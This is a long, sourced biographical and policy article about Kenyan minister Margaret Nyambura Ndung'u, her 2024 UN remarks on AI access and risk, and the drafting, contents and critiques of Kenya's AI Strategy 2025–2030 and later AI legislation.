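# Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u on Kenya's national AI strategy and AI safety cooperation

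## Who Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u is and what office she held

Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u is a Kenyan information scientist who served as Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, the minister responsible for Kenya's digital policy. She took office on 8 August 2024, and President William Ruto announced her replacement nineteen weeks later, on 19 December. Her views on AI are of interest because she ran the ministry while Kenya was drafting its first national plan for artificial intelligence, the Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 (the Strategy). In November 2024, also during her tenure, Kenya became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which nine countries and the European Commission set up to cooperate on testing advanced AI systems and studying their risks. The Strategy came out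 after she had left, and another official represented Kenya at the Network's launch, so her dates in office alone do not show that she was responsible for either.

### Research and internet governance

Ndung'u earned her first degree, in information sciences, at Moi University. She then earned an MBA and a doctorate in information systems at the University of Nairobi and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Tshwane University of Technology in South Africa. The biography from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, *Dr. Margaret Nyambura Ndung’u*, lists 28 years of experience in the field and a certificate in internet governance and cybersecurity diplomacy. The Internet Governance Forum's profile *Margaret Nyambura Ndung’u* dates the doctorate to 2011 but gives its subject as computer science.

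In her thesis, she examined how new technologies contribute to the quality of life of low-income households in Kenya, according to The Star's *Cheap internet, cyber security top my priorities* (2024). Much of her later work was on related questions. She became the lead Kenya partner of Research ICT Africa, a digital policy research institute, and managed the Kenyan side of its projects. Research ICT Africa's *Margaret Nyambura Ndung’u* lists the World Bank, Vodafone and Canada's International Development Research Centre among her project funders. She also lectured part time at the University of Nairobi's School of Computing and Informatics. The University of Cape Town's *Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u* mentions INIIT Kenya, a consultancy she founded and directed.

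Ndung'u also drafted a good deal of policy alongside her research. She was a senior expert for the African Union Commission on the Policy and Regulation Initiative for Digital Africa, an EU-funded project. She helped with the African Union's internet governance strategy for 2019–2023 and its 2024 child online safety policy. In Kenya, she worked on the National ICT Master Plan and then on the National Digital Masterplan 2022–2032. HapaKenya's *Former ICT Minister Margaret Ndungu Appointed to UNDP Digital Public Infrastructure Strategic* (2025) describes her as playing "a pivotal role" in the second plan, but her own ministry wrote only that she had been seconded to help develop and implement such plans. The ministry's account is probably more accurate, since it had no reason to play down the role of its own head.

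There is little sign of AI in this background. The Internet Governance Forum and the University of Cape Town list nearly the same interests for her: internet governance, cyber diplomacy, cybersecurity, gender equity and child online safety. When Ruto nominated her, Mwanaspoti's *Full in tray* credited her with a background in internet governance that "spans" AI, cybersecurity and internet infrastructure. That reads more like a description of a broad field than of any work she had done on AI. The article also said she had hardly any public profile.

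### The Cabinet Secretary and the Special Envoy

A Cabinet Secretary heads a Kenyan ministry and is not a member of parliament. The President nominates a candidate and can appoint them only if the National Assembly approves. Mzalendo's *National Assembly Hansard* (2024) records the debate of 7 August 2024, when members discussed these rules and voted on Ndung'u and nineteen other nominees. Junet Mohamed, who seconded the motion, recalled that before the present constitution presidents had appointed and dismissed ministers as they liked. The President still needs no one's consent to dismiss a Cabinet Secretary. The Majority Leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, explained that the President may dismiss one or move one to another ministry, but that the constitution does not provide for a milder measure such as suspension.

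A ministry also keeps working without a minister. At the same sitting one member, Oundo, reminded the Speaker of a ruling from the weeks when Kenya had no Cabinet Secretaries. The ruling was that the Principal Secretary, a ministry's senior civil servant, was still in office and could prepare an answer for the House. This affects how much credit a minister should get for a ministry's work, especially for a document like the Strategy, which took longer to prepare than Ndung'u spent in the post.

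The Special Envoy on Technology is a different office. Its holder, Ambassador Philip Thigo, handles technology diplomacy and does not head a ministry. Kenya's representation in the Internet Governance Forum gives some idea of where the office sits in government. As a host country, Kenya has a co-chair's seat on the group that helps plan the forum. The forum's *MAG 2026 Members* lists Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the Principal Secretary for foreign affairs, in that seat and Thigo as his alternate. The ICT ministry holds neither place, although internet governance is its subject.

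The two offices overlap, since ministers also represent Kenya abroad. Ndung'u spoke on AI at the United Nations in September 2024, and Thigo represented Kenya at the launch of the Network two months later. A position that reports attribute to "Kenya" in those months could have come from either of them, or from officials who worked under neither.

### Nomination and vetting

After weeks of protests led by young Kenyans, Ruto dismissed his Cabinet in July 2024 and promised a "broad-based" government. On 19 July he nominated a first batch of ten Cabinet Secretaries and an Attorney-General, including Ndung'u to replace Eliud Owalo at the ICT ministry. Ruto (2024), in *On the Constitution of the National Government Cabinet*, listed the matters he considered urgent: food prices, jobs, the use of public money, debt, and a more inclusive government. He did not list technology or explain why he chose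 any particular nominee.

Ndung'u set out her priorities in a video interview, which The Star reported on 30 July. The first was access to the internet and its cost, in towns and in the countryside. She also wanted to work on the gap between men and women in the use of digital technology, which she called very prominent, and on children's safety online, saying "we are all going digital but we are forgetting the child". Her other priorities were cybersecurity, data protection and ethical behaviour in the digital space. She did not mention AI, though some of these concerns, most obviously data protection, also apply to AI policy.

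She appeared before the National Assembly's Committee on Appointments on Friday 2 August (Citizen Digital, 2024). By Ichung'wah's account, the committee questioned every nominee in person and sought references from the anti-corruption commission, the tax authority and the criminal investigators. It also received 837 submissions from the public, of which 181 met the legal requirement of a sworn statement. Most of these, 163, objected to ten nominees whom Ruto had just dismissed from the previous Cabinet. Ndung'u, a newcomer, was not among the ten. The committee rejected one nominee, Stella Soi Lang'at, partly because she had not shown an adequate grasp of the ministry she was to lead, a criticism it did not make of Ndung'u.

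It is unclear whether anyone on the committee asked her about AI that day. Her successor, William Kabogo, a former governor of Kiambu County, told the same committee in January 2025 that he would introduce laws against cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, and conceded that Kenya had limited capacity to respond quickly to attacks, according to Eastleigh Voice's *ICT CS nominee Kabogo vows to introduce laws*. The contrast is easy to overstate, because his hearing came five months after hers, when the Strategy was close to publication or already out in draft, and any nominee would have needed to prepare something on AI.

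### Dates in office

Her tenure began in August 2024. The National Assembly approved her by name on Wednesday 7 August, in the motion in Mzalendo's *Taking into consideration the findings of the Committee on Appointments* (2024). Parliament of Kenya's *House Approves 19 of the 20 Vetted CS Nominees* (2024) mistakenly gives the day as Thursday. The new ministers took their oaths on 8 August. In *During the Swearing-in Ceremony of Newly Appointed Cabinet Secretaries*, Ruto (2024) did not name them individually but referred to the people who had begun work that day. He promised to use information technology against corruption by putting public procurement online, but did not mention AI.

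The date her tenure ended is less clear. On 19 December Ruto reshuffled the Cabinet again and chose Kabogo for her ministry. Techweez's *Kabogo in Cabinet Reshuffle* (2024) counts him as its third Cabinet Secretary in five months. Like her, Kabogo needed parliament's approval. The committee heard him on 14 January 2025 and backed him two days later, as Kisia (2025) reported in *Committee approves nomination of Kagwe, Kinyanjui and Kabogo as CSs*, but the full House still had to vote, so he cannot have taken over the ministry before then. Accounts of her tenure differ on whether it includes the roughly four weeks after the reshuffle. Parliament already called her the "immediate former" Cabinet Secretary in its notice of the January hearings, so 19 December is the more sensible end date. The gap matters because the draft of the Strategy appeared in January 2025.

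Ruto offered diplomatic posts to Ndung'u and other ministers he had dropped. She was to be High Commissioner to Ghana, while the former agriculture minister was to go to Brazil and the former sports minister to the United Nations Environment Programme in Nairobi. Parliament of Kenya's *Parliament to hold approval hearings for Cabinet Secretaries, Ambassadors, and Diplomats* lists her hearing for the morning of 10 January 2025. She declined the post in a letter to the parliamentary committee, citing personal reasons, according to Pulse Kenya's *Ex-CS rejects Ruto's ambassadorial appointment* (2025). She never held the post, so descriptions of her as a diplomat based on this offer are mistaken.

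### After the ministry

Ndung'u went back to research and advisory work. Her best-known appointment since then is to the UN's DPI Safeguards Strategic Advisory Board, announced on 31 July 2025. DPI, or digital public infrastructure, is the shared systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which public and private services run. Some Kenyan coverage misdescribed her role, including Kimani (2025), *Former ICT CS Margaret Nyambura named senior researcher in UN-backed initiative*, which reported that she had become a senior researcher at the board. She is a board member, and the UN's announcement, which Nairobi Leo quoted, used "Senior Researcher & Digital Policy Specialist" to describe her profession.

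The board advises on the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, a set of guidelines. The UN released it in New York in September 2024 to coincide with the adoption of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among its member states on digital cooperation, according to UNDP's *UN Releases Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* (2024). Ndung'u was Kenya's minister at the time. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the UN Development Programme run the board together. Members give independent advice on how countries should adopt and apply the guidelines and how the guidelines should change over time, and are also meant to make them better known. The aim is "safeguards-by-default", which means that governments build protections into a system from the start instead of adding them after something goes wrong. No government has to follow any of this advice.

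HapaKenya lists nine members, including executives from Amazon Web Services and Mastercard, an official from Brazil's public services ministry and a director at the Asian Development Bank. The other African member is Muhammadou Kah, the Gambia's ambassador in Geneva. The Gambia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said he was chosen partly for his expertise in AI, in *Amb. Prof. Muhammadou M.O. Kah Appointed to UN DPI Safeguards Strategic Advisory* (2025). As part of the wider initiative, the two UN bodies have since invited officials and technical experts to join working groups for 2026–2027 on financing, governance and technical safeguards, according to CADE's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups*.

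In 2025 she joined the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics, investors and civil society groups that works on free expression and privacy online. Its member page, *Margaret Nyambura Ndung’u*, also lists her as a senior associate of Research ICT Africa and still its lead partner in Kenya. She sits on the Digital Innovation Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. ITU's *Board Members* (2023, since updated) describes her as an expert in technology for development and lists Kabogo separately as Cabinet Secretary, so she evidently does not represent the ministry on the board.

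None of these posts is mainly about AI, although digital public infrastructure overlaps with AI policy where governments use automated systems to run public services. As of December 2026, no later public statement by her on AI was known.

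## Her argument at the United Nations: access to AI and control of its risks together

Ndung'u made her fullest known statement on AI governance in New York in September 2024, about six weeks after taking office. She argued that developing countries should gain access to AI while they work on its risks, because they cannot govern a technology they neither have nor understand. She had not mentioned AI in her first reported remarks at the ministry in August, when she promised an inclusive, open and safe digital space, according to Nairobi Business Monthly's *ICT CS Ndung’u assures inclusive, open and safe digital space* (2024).

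No transcript of the New York speech is known. Githinji reported it for a Kenyan government website in *Kenya advancing policies for optimal deployment of artificial intelligence*, quoting two passages and paraphrasing the rest, including the central step of the argument.

### The session and the agreements she praised

Ndung'u spoke at a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, on the sidelines of the 79th UN General Assembly. This was almost certainly the event where the US Secretary of State spoke on 23 September, since the titles are nearly identical. The United States appears to have hosted it, but it is unclear whether other governments co-hosted. Ndung'u does not appear in the State Department's transcript, which ends after speeches by company representatives. The programme evidently continued after that, since an Amazon executive told the audience it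 would hear about a Malaysian company "later today", and she may have spoken then.

At that event, Blinken announced a partnership with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to offer poorer countries computing power, training and locally relevant data (Blinken, 2024, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*). The US government promised $33 million, some of it subject to agreement with Congress, and Blinken said public and private commitments together came to over $100 million.

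Ndung'u praised the US-led resolution on AI, which the General Assembly had adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). More than 120 other member states backed it (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Kenya was among the 55 sponsors of the 11 March draft, but Ndung'u became minister almost five months later, so the decision to sponsor it was not hers.

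In the draft, the sponsors resolved to close the AI gap between and within countries, and asked for funding, training and technology transfer to help developing countries do so. They encouraged each government to develop its own rules and called on all states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is not legally binding.

She also welcomed the Global Digital Compact. In its passage on AI, which appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, UN members agreed to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Githinji reports that she praised a "Global Digital Dialogue", which is probably a slip for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

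### What she argued

Ndung'u began by complaining that much of the international debate is about "cutting-edge technology and advanced use cases", often with an underlying risk-based approach. Under such an approach, a regulator sets duties for an AI system according to how much harm it could do, as the European Union does in its AI Act. She said that many developing countries are in a very different position, and that "you cannot govern what you do not have, produce, or fully understand".

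She next argued, in Githinji's paraphrase, that efforts to "derisk" AI must go hand in hand with better access to it, "not as a precondition but as part of a balanced approach". It isn't clear what the precondition would be. On the most literal reading it is the work on risk, so a poor country should not have to prove that it can control AI before it gets any. That would be a message to the countries and companies that hold the technology. She could also have meant that access is not a precondition, so a country need not wait for the technology before it starts on the risks. That would be a message to governments tempted to put regulation off. On either reading she wanted access and risk control to advance together, but a single paraphrased sentence cannot support much more than that.

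Githinji reported that she also said rules should reduce the risks of AI without imposing insurmountable obstacles and compliance costs on private companies. The article gives no example of a rule that would cost too much, and it is unclear whether she had in mind Kenyan start-ups or the large foreign companies that supply the most advanced systems. The reasons for sparing each group are different.

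Her last point was that developing countries need help from abroad. She called international collaboration essential for building skills, sharing knowledge and closing gaps in technology. She said the UN initiatives "lay out the foundation to address information asymmetries", in which some governments and companies know far more about AI than others. This follows from her earlier remark about understanding, because a government that lacks the knowledge to judge an AI system can try to get it from those who have it.

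Most of this would have been uncontroversial to that audience. The resolution already paired wider access with safeguards, and Blinken spent most of his speech on both. Ndung'u's best-known line, which is the most distinctive part of her speech and the easiest to attack, suggests that a country needs access to AI before it can govern it. Blinken instead called governance the foundation for making AI more inclusive.

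Githinji's article ends with Kenya's plans for wider access: 100,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, 25,000 public Wi-Fi hotspots and 1,450 digital hubs in villages. It is unclear how much of this came from the speech. The plans would bring more people online, which was Ndung'u's first priority before she took office. But building or testing AI also requires computing power, data and trained researchers.

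### The guidelines she said Kenya had

According to Githinji, Ndung'u also said that Kenya had developed guidelines to assess, understand and mitigate the risks of AI systems, especially in cybersecurity and national infrastructure. This claim is in some tension with the idea that countries without the technology cannot govern it. Githinji did not name the guidelines, and no known Kenyan document from that time fits the description well.

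The nearest match is the Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI applications* (2024), a draft set of recommendations for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It covers typical threats and risks to AI systems and ways to mitigate them. Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* reports that the bureau took public comments from 8 April to 13 June 2024. KICTANet's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop where participants discussed how well the draft fits international principles and Kenyan conditions. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* lists the code as neither finalised nor gazetted, and adds that Kenya has no law specifically on AI.

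She may also have meant Kenya's 2024 rules on critical information infrastructure, which match her reference to cybersecurity and national infrastructure. But Kenya Law's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (The Critical Information Infrastructure and Cybercrime Management) Regulations* deals with computer security in general, and regulations are not guidelines. She may have meant the draft code, or an internal document that the government never published. If she meant the draft code, "has developed" overstated its progress.

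### Can a country govern AI that it does not make?

Taken literally, Ndung'u's sentence is too strong. Governments regulate imported medicines and cars without making either. According to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Kenya had done something similar with digital technology when it temporarily banned WorldCoin, a financial network with roots in AI research, over its handling of personal data. Kenyan officials needed to know what data the company was collecting from Kenyans and whether it could lawfully do so, but they did not need to be able to build the system themselves.

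The claim that Kenya did "not have" AI is also doubtful. The Amazon executive at Blinken's event described a Kenyan health service, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, that uses AI to answer mothers' questions and refer those at risk. The service was reaching 1.5 million mothers. If such a service gives a mother dangerous advice, she needs someone in Kenya to complain to, even if the model came from abroad.

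Her point about understanding is more convincing. A regulator without technical staff has to take a supplier's word for how a system performs, and may write rules it can't enforce. But nobody fully understands today's most advanced models, including the companies that train them, so if full understanding were necessary, no government could regulate AI. It is much easier to defend a more modest version of her claim, that a country governs AI badly when it cannot examine it. But this is also a reason to start early, because an importing country can suffer harm well before it has its own AI industry.

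Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, has described how such harm arises. She works at Research ICT Africa, where Ndung'u is a senior associate, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva by calling on countries to align how they test AI and measure its risks. Later that month, Orembo (2026) argued in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that Guterres took for granted that countries already agreed on what safety means, while the speeches that followed raised the question of who gets to define it. Most international safety work, in her account, deals with "model risks", such as a powerful system deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. She accepts that these are serious, but argues that many of the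 harms Africans experience are "deployment risks", which depend on who uses a system, on whom, and whether anyone can challenge the result.

Her examples are ordinary. A credit-scoring system can shut out informal workers who have no financial records. An automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported cases in which machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a potentially fatal mistake in a medical instruction. A model can pass every test for advanced capabilities and still cause such harms, because testers seldom include the languages and conditions in which Africans will use it. Orembo adds that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, regulators and the press are strong enough to act on them.

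Orembo was not writing about Ndung'u, and both think the international debate focuses too much on the most advanced technology and want developing countries to have more expertise. But Orembo's examples are evidence against the claim that a country must have or produce AI before governing it, since they involve people already living with systems made elsewhere. Ndung'u could reply that she never asked anyone to wait, because she wanted work on risk and access to go together. The skills she sought from abroad could include the ability to test an imported system in Swahili or in a Kenyan clinic.

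That is a fair reply, but it leaves out who would pay for testing. If governments are to spare companies the expense, the state or foreign donors must cover it, and Githinji's article reports no proposal from her for funding it. Blinken's offer would not have gone far, because the $23 million he wanted was for AI governance, human rights, development and cultural exchanges combined, and not for Kenya alone. The article also gives no example of a person or group harmed by AI.

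### The Smart Government Summit

She was more specific about a week later, in a keynote speech at the Smart Government Summit in Nairobi, held on 2 and 3 October 2024 on the theme of AI in government. CIO Africa's *ICT CS Dr Margaret Ndung’u Officially Kicks Off The Smart Government Summit* quotes the speech at some length, so its wording is better documented than that of the UN speech.

Ndung'u warned that digital platforms and "technologies like generative AI" were making misinformation and disinformation worse, weakening democratic processes and public trust. She proposed that institutions use AI-powered fact-checking tools and that the government run public awareness campaigns. She also called for a national cybersecurity policy and a cybersecurity agency, noting that Kenya had detected more than 1.7 billion cyber threats in seven years. That figure covers cyber threats in general and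 doesn't measure the danger from AI. She added that workers should learn to use AI while keeping its ethical side in mind.

In this speech she identified a harm from a technology that Kenya mostly imports and wanted the government to act on it at once, though what she said in New York had seemed to rule this out. The speech therefore supports the milder reading of her UN argument.

After that summer's protests, the official fact-checking tools she proposed could easily end up flagging criticism of the government as false. Automated checkers also make mistakes, probably more often in languages with little training data. CIO Africa does not report her saying who would run the tools or how a person could contest a verdict. At the same summit, Kenya's Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, instead urged organisations to put individual rights first and to report data breaches within 72 hours,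 according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Data Commissioner Urges Balance of Security, Privacy, and Digital Transformation* (2024).

No later speech on AI by Ndung'u as minister is known. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 High-Level Track* (2024) lists her as a speaker for its December meeting, but this does not establish that she spoke there or that she discussed AI.

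### How her position compares with the African Union's

African governments had agreed on a common approach by the time she spoke. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy's five focus areas are using AI's benefits, reducing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating across borders and attracting investment. Like Ndung'u, the African Union wanted to widen access to AI and control its risks at the same time.

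The African Union and Ndung'u differ somewhat on the risk-based approach. The African Union recommended "agile, forward-looking and risk-based regulations" and expected them to encourage innovation. Ndung'u also asked for agility, but she associated the risk-based approach with a debate far from the reality of developing countries. She did not reject it, and she may have had less reason to be wary of it than she thought. If duties rise with the potential for harm, a small company with a harmless product should have few duties, as she wanted for the private sector.

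The African Union also had a better answer to how a country can govern AI it does not produce. It said member states should first enforce their existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and competition, and amend them where necessary. Then they should look for gaps, for example in the rules for government purchases of AI or for its use in medical devices. A government can do much of this without an AI industry. The African Union was also more direct about imports, warning that AI from outside the continent could undermine national sovereignty and that applications made elsewhere would often be unsuited to African conditions.

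The African Union's long policy document went into far more detail than Ndung'u's short speech, proposing independent oversight bodies, public registers of the AI systems in use and a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. The difference over funding is more important. The African Union welcomed foreign partners but wanted AI development to depend mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent would control its own capabilities. Ndung'u stressed international collaboration at an event where the US government and American companies were offering help, and Githinji's article does not mention any concern about depending on them.

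## Kenya's national AI strategy: what was done under her and after her

Work on the Strategy began four months before Ndung'u took office, and her successor launched it a little over three months after Ruto replaced her. She ran the ministry while officials and consultants were gathering views and writing the text. It is hard to tell how much she contributed, because the final document does not name her.

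### Drafting and consultation

The National Digital Masterplan 2022–2032 had already called for a national AI strategy before 2024, according to the ICT ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Ndung'u had worked on the masterplan, but it is unclear whether she dealt with its passage on AI.

The ministry started drafting the strategy with German and EU support on 8 April 2024, when Eliud Owalo was Cabinet Secretary. GIZ, the German development agency, managed this support, and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international data network, carried out the project. The lead consultant was Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi. Seven ministry officials and one GIZ representative sat on the steering committee.

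The consultants first held three workshops, whose participants elected a smaller working group. They then interviewed officials and donors, ran focus groups, held town hall meetings in county innovation hubs and put a survey online, which drew responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. The drafters derived 593 possible measures from this and kept those they graded "vital to survival as Kenya", according to the ministry's January draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (2025). The measures they kept included a national chip factory, which suggests the grading was not very strict.

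The ministry consulted the private sector on 16 August, eight days into Ndung'u's term. Officials had presumably arranged the meeting before she arrived. The ministry did not publish dates for most of the other consultations, so it is unclear how many took place during her term. A complete draft existed by January, so much of the drafting must have happened in the autumn, and she was in office for most of that period.

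The public saw that draft only after Ruto announced her replacement. In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, the ministry asked for submissions by 19 January 2025, three days after a parliamentary committee backed Kabogo's nomination. The ministry was between ministers for most of the consultation. Comments went to the steering committee, care of the Principal Secretary. Kabogo launched the final text in Nairobi on 27 March 2025.

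### Who signed it, and whether it mentions her

The January draft has no foreword or acknowledgments. Kabogo signed the foreword to the final text, and the Principal Secretary, John Tanui, signed the acknowledgments. Neither named Ndung'u, and she does not appear in the lists of contributors at the end. Diana Nyakundi of Research ICT Africa, where Ndung'u had been lead Kenya partner, sat on the working group, but this is not evidence of anything Ndung'u did as minister.

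In the acknowledgments, Tanui thanked "our Cabinet Secretary" without giving a name, and added, "Her support has been essential in guiding this process." The pronoun fits only Ndung'u, because the other two ministers who held the post during the drafting, Owalo and Kabogo, are men. Most likely someone wrote the passage before the reshuffle and nobody updated it. The launched version has at least one other leftover, an editor's note from the January draft to "expand this definition". Tanui may instead have meant to thank Ndung'u after she had left, but then he would presumably have called her the former Cabinet Secretary.

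This is the best evidence that she supported the work, but it is weak, because senior civil servants routinely thank their ministers and Tanui did not connect her with any particular provision.

Ndung'u spoke about AI policy in general terms in New York and Nairobi, but there is no known statement by her on the Strategy itself. One may well exist, since coverage of her speeches was patchy.

### What the Strategy contains

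The ministry's aim is for Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research, innovation and commercialisation. The plan has three pillars:

- **Digital infrastructure:** wider broadband coverage, three data centres suited to AI within five years, and a domestic factory for AI chips in the same period.
- **Data:** a national data policy, common standards for sharing data, and tighter requirements on where organisations store data about Kenyans.
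- **Research and innovation:** research centres in different regions, support for start-ups, and AI models for local problems, with a preference for small models that can run on modest devices.

Four "enablers" support the pillars: governance, skills, investment, and ethics and inclusion. The ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched* reports that Kabogo called the second pillar "Data and AI Governance" at the launch, giving governance more prominence than it has in the strategy document. He also promised that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny" and not spectators.

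The priority sectors are healthcare, education, agriculture, public services, security, small businesses, the creative industries and sustainability. The ministry added sustainability after the January draft. Proposed uses include a chatbot that would answer questions about pregnancy and childbirth in local languages, and a system that would advise farmers on fertiliser.

The Strategy will require Sh152 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion, according to *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026). That figure does not appear in the Strategy, so it is unclear what it covers or who would pay. Njaaga calls the launch recent in an article published a year after it, so the estimate may be older than the article. The sum looks small relative to the ambitions, because one advanced chip factory can cost several times as much. The ministry proposed a national innovation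 fund, tax breaks and partnerships with private investors, but did not say how much each should raise.

### Risks and safety testing

The drafters listed the concerns they had heard from Kenyans, including job losses, unequal access, misuse of personal data, biased decisions, surveillance, and the energy that data centres and large models consume. They also warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and false information. Nearly all of these are what Orembo calls deployment risks. The drafters did not discuss AI systems escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, although they mentioned the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where such dangers were a main subject.

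The ministry planned to start with a national AI policy and a "soft regulatory framework", meaning guidance and standards rather than binding rules. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, would show what rules Kenya needs. Parliament would pass an AI law only later, "as AI matures in Kenya". The government would be stricter about its own use of AI from the start. Public bodies would have to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and citizens would get a way to complain, possibly through the ombudsman.

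The plans for safety testing take up three lines in a table. Kenya would write its own ethical and safety standards, check AI systems against them, and set up "a national AI risk and safety institute". The third resembles an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The ministry gave no date or budget for it and did not say which agency would run it or which systems it would test. The only measure of success for all three plans is the number of standards and regulations Kenya adopts, so the government could meet the target without testing any AI systems.

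The ministry strengthened the safety provisions slightly between January and March 2025. In the draft, developers would show they met the standards through "conformity assessment schemes" and technical specifications. The final text adds "safety audits", which suggests someone would inspect the systems themselves. It also adds "monitoring and oversight mechanisms" to the description of the legal framework, and a passage in the introduction on cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance. The ministry did not explain these changes. They may have come from public comments, officials or the new minister, but probably not from Ndung'u, who had left by then. The safety institute was already in the draft, so the idea may date from her term or earlier.

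The plans for international cooperation are broad. They cover a programme of technology diplomacy, agreement with other countries on AI standards, and compatible data, tax and cybersecurity laws across East Africa. The ministry did not mention the Network, although Kenya had joined it four months before the launch.

### How it compares with what she said at the United Nations

Ndung'u had argued in New York that developing countries need access to AI while they work on its risks, and the Strategy takes much the same position. It says that Kenyans want to be "not just consumers but also producers" of AI, and that building AI at home would protect the country from foreign systems that do not suit it. This is close to her claim that a country cannot govern AI it does not have or produce. The Strategy also expresses the same worry about burdening companies with rules, and the same wish for help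 from abroad with skills and technology.

Two of her proposals in Nairobi that October, a national cybersecurity policy and public campaigns against false information, are also among the Strategy's projects.

The drafters, however, were much more wary of foreign companies than she had been in New York, where American firms were offering help. They reported widespread concern about "data colonialism" and warned that reliance on foreign money could limit the independence of Kenyan AI. They also described the European Union's risk-based approach without her scepticism. They did not treat producing AI as a condition for regulating it, since the impact assessments would apply to any system the government uses, including imported ones.

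None of this shows that she wrote any part of the Strategy. Drafting began four months before she arrived, and people in the focus groups raised some of the same points, including the danger of overregulating small firms. The African Union had agreed on a similar balance in July 2024. Work on the Strategy could instead have influenced her speech, because a minister six weeks into the job would naturally rely on her officials for a speech, and they were then working on the Strategy.

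### Criticism of the Strategy

Critics have objected that the Strategy gives indigenous communities a limited role, and its text largely supports this criticism. People in the focus groups and town halls asked for AI that draws on indigenous knowledge, and the ministry promised to respect Kenyan culture and use local languages. But the groups listed as convening the town halls include an organisation for disabled people and none of indigenous peoples. The plan for inclusion mentions women, people with disabilities and "other underrepresented groups". The town halls were also held in technology hubs, which made people far from the towns less likely to attend. No official reply to this criticism is known.

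The drafters' ranking of interested parties points to a wider problem, because it gives regulators a smaller part than the companies they would regulate. The drafters said that developers, researchers and investors, a group that includes foreign donors, "must be involved". Citizens, whom they counted among the customers for AI, would be "involved periodically". They rated the regulators, including the Data Protection Commissioner, as having low interest in the Strategy and wanted them only to be "kept informed".

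Another objection is that Kenya has no law specifically on AI. The ministry conceded this in the Strategy, where it called the existing laws on data protection, computer misuse and consumer rights insufficient. Its answer was to have soft rules first and an Act later, as described above. In the online survey, some respondents wanted AI to develop before the government regulated it, while others wanted clear laws from the outset.

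There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a law written too early could fix definitions that soon go out of date, and Kenya has few specialists who could enforce it. But the Strategy's phrase "as AI matures" sets no date, and the Strategy has no test for deciding when that point has come. Meanwhile, a person wrongly refused a loan by an automated system has to rely on laws that the ministry itself considers inadequate.

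### Policy and legislation since the launch

The first big task after the launch was the national AI policy. iAfrica reports that work on it began in late 2025 with a national workshop. The ministry leads the process, with KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, as its main partner and with support from the British High Commission in Nairobi. Foreign governments have helped with both the Strategy and the policy meant to carry it out.

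By August 2026 the government had a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies. The draft would create a national steering committee, a council established by law, and a secretariat in the ICT ministry, and would give regulators and county governments a role, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. CIPIT is a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A separate draft data governance policy from May 2026 warns against passing stand-alone laws without a common framework.

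On 30 June 2026 Ruto's Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate AI policy across government and oversee work on governance frameworks, as Etyang (2026) reported in *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*. CIPIT welcomed the committee as a way to settle disputes between ministries over responsibilities and money, but added that its value would depend on how it worked in practice. Two people from CIPIT had helped to prepare the Strategy, so the centre's assessment is not entirely independent. CIPIT's account of progress since the Strategy's launch does not mention the risk and safety institute.

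Parliament was meanwhile considering a law that went further than the Strategy proposed for this stage. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which would create an AI Commissioner with powers to register AI systems, audit them and investigate complaints. The Commissioner would also assess risks and keep checking products after their release, according to EY (2026). An AI Authority would set standards and run sandboxes, and a third body would advise the government. Penalties would include fines of up to Sh5 million (about $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as making harmful deepfakes.

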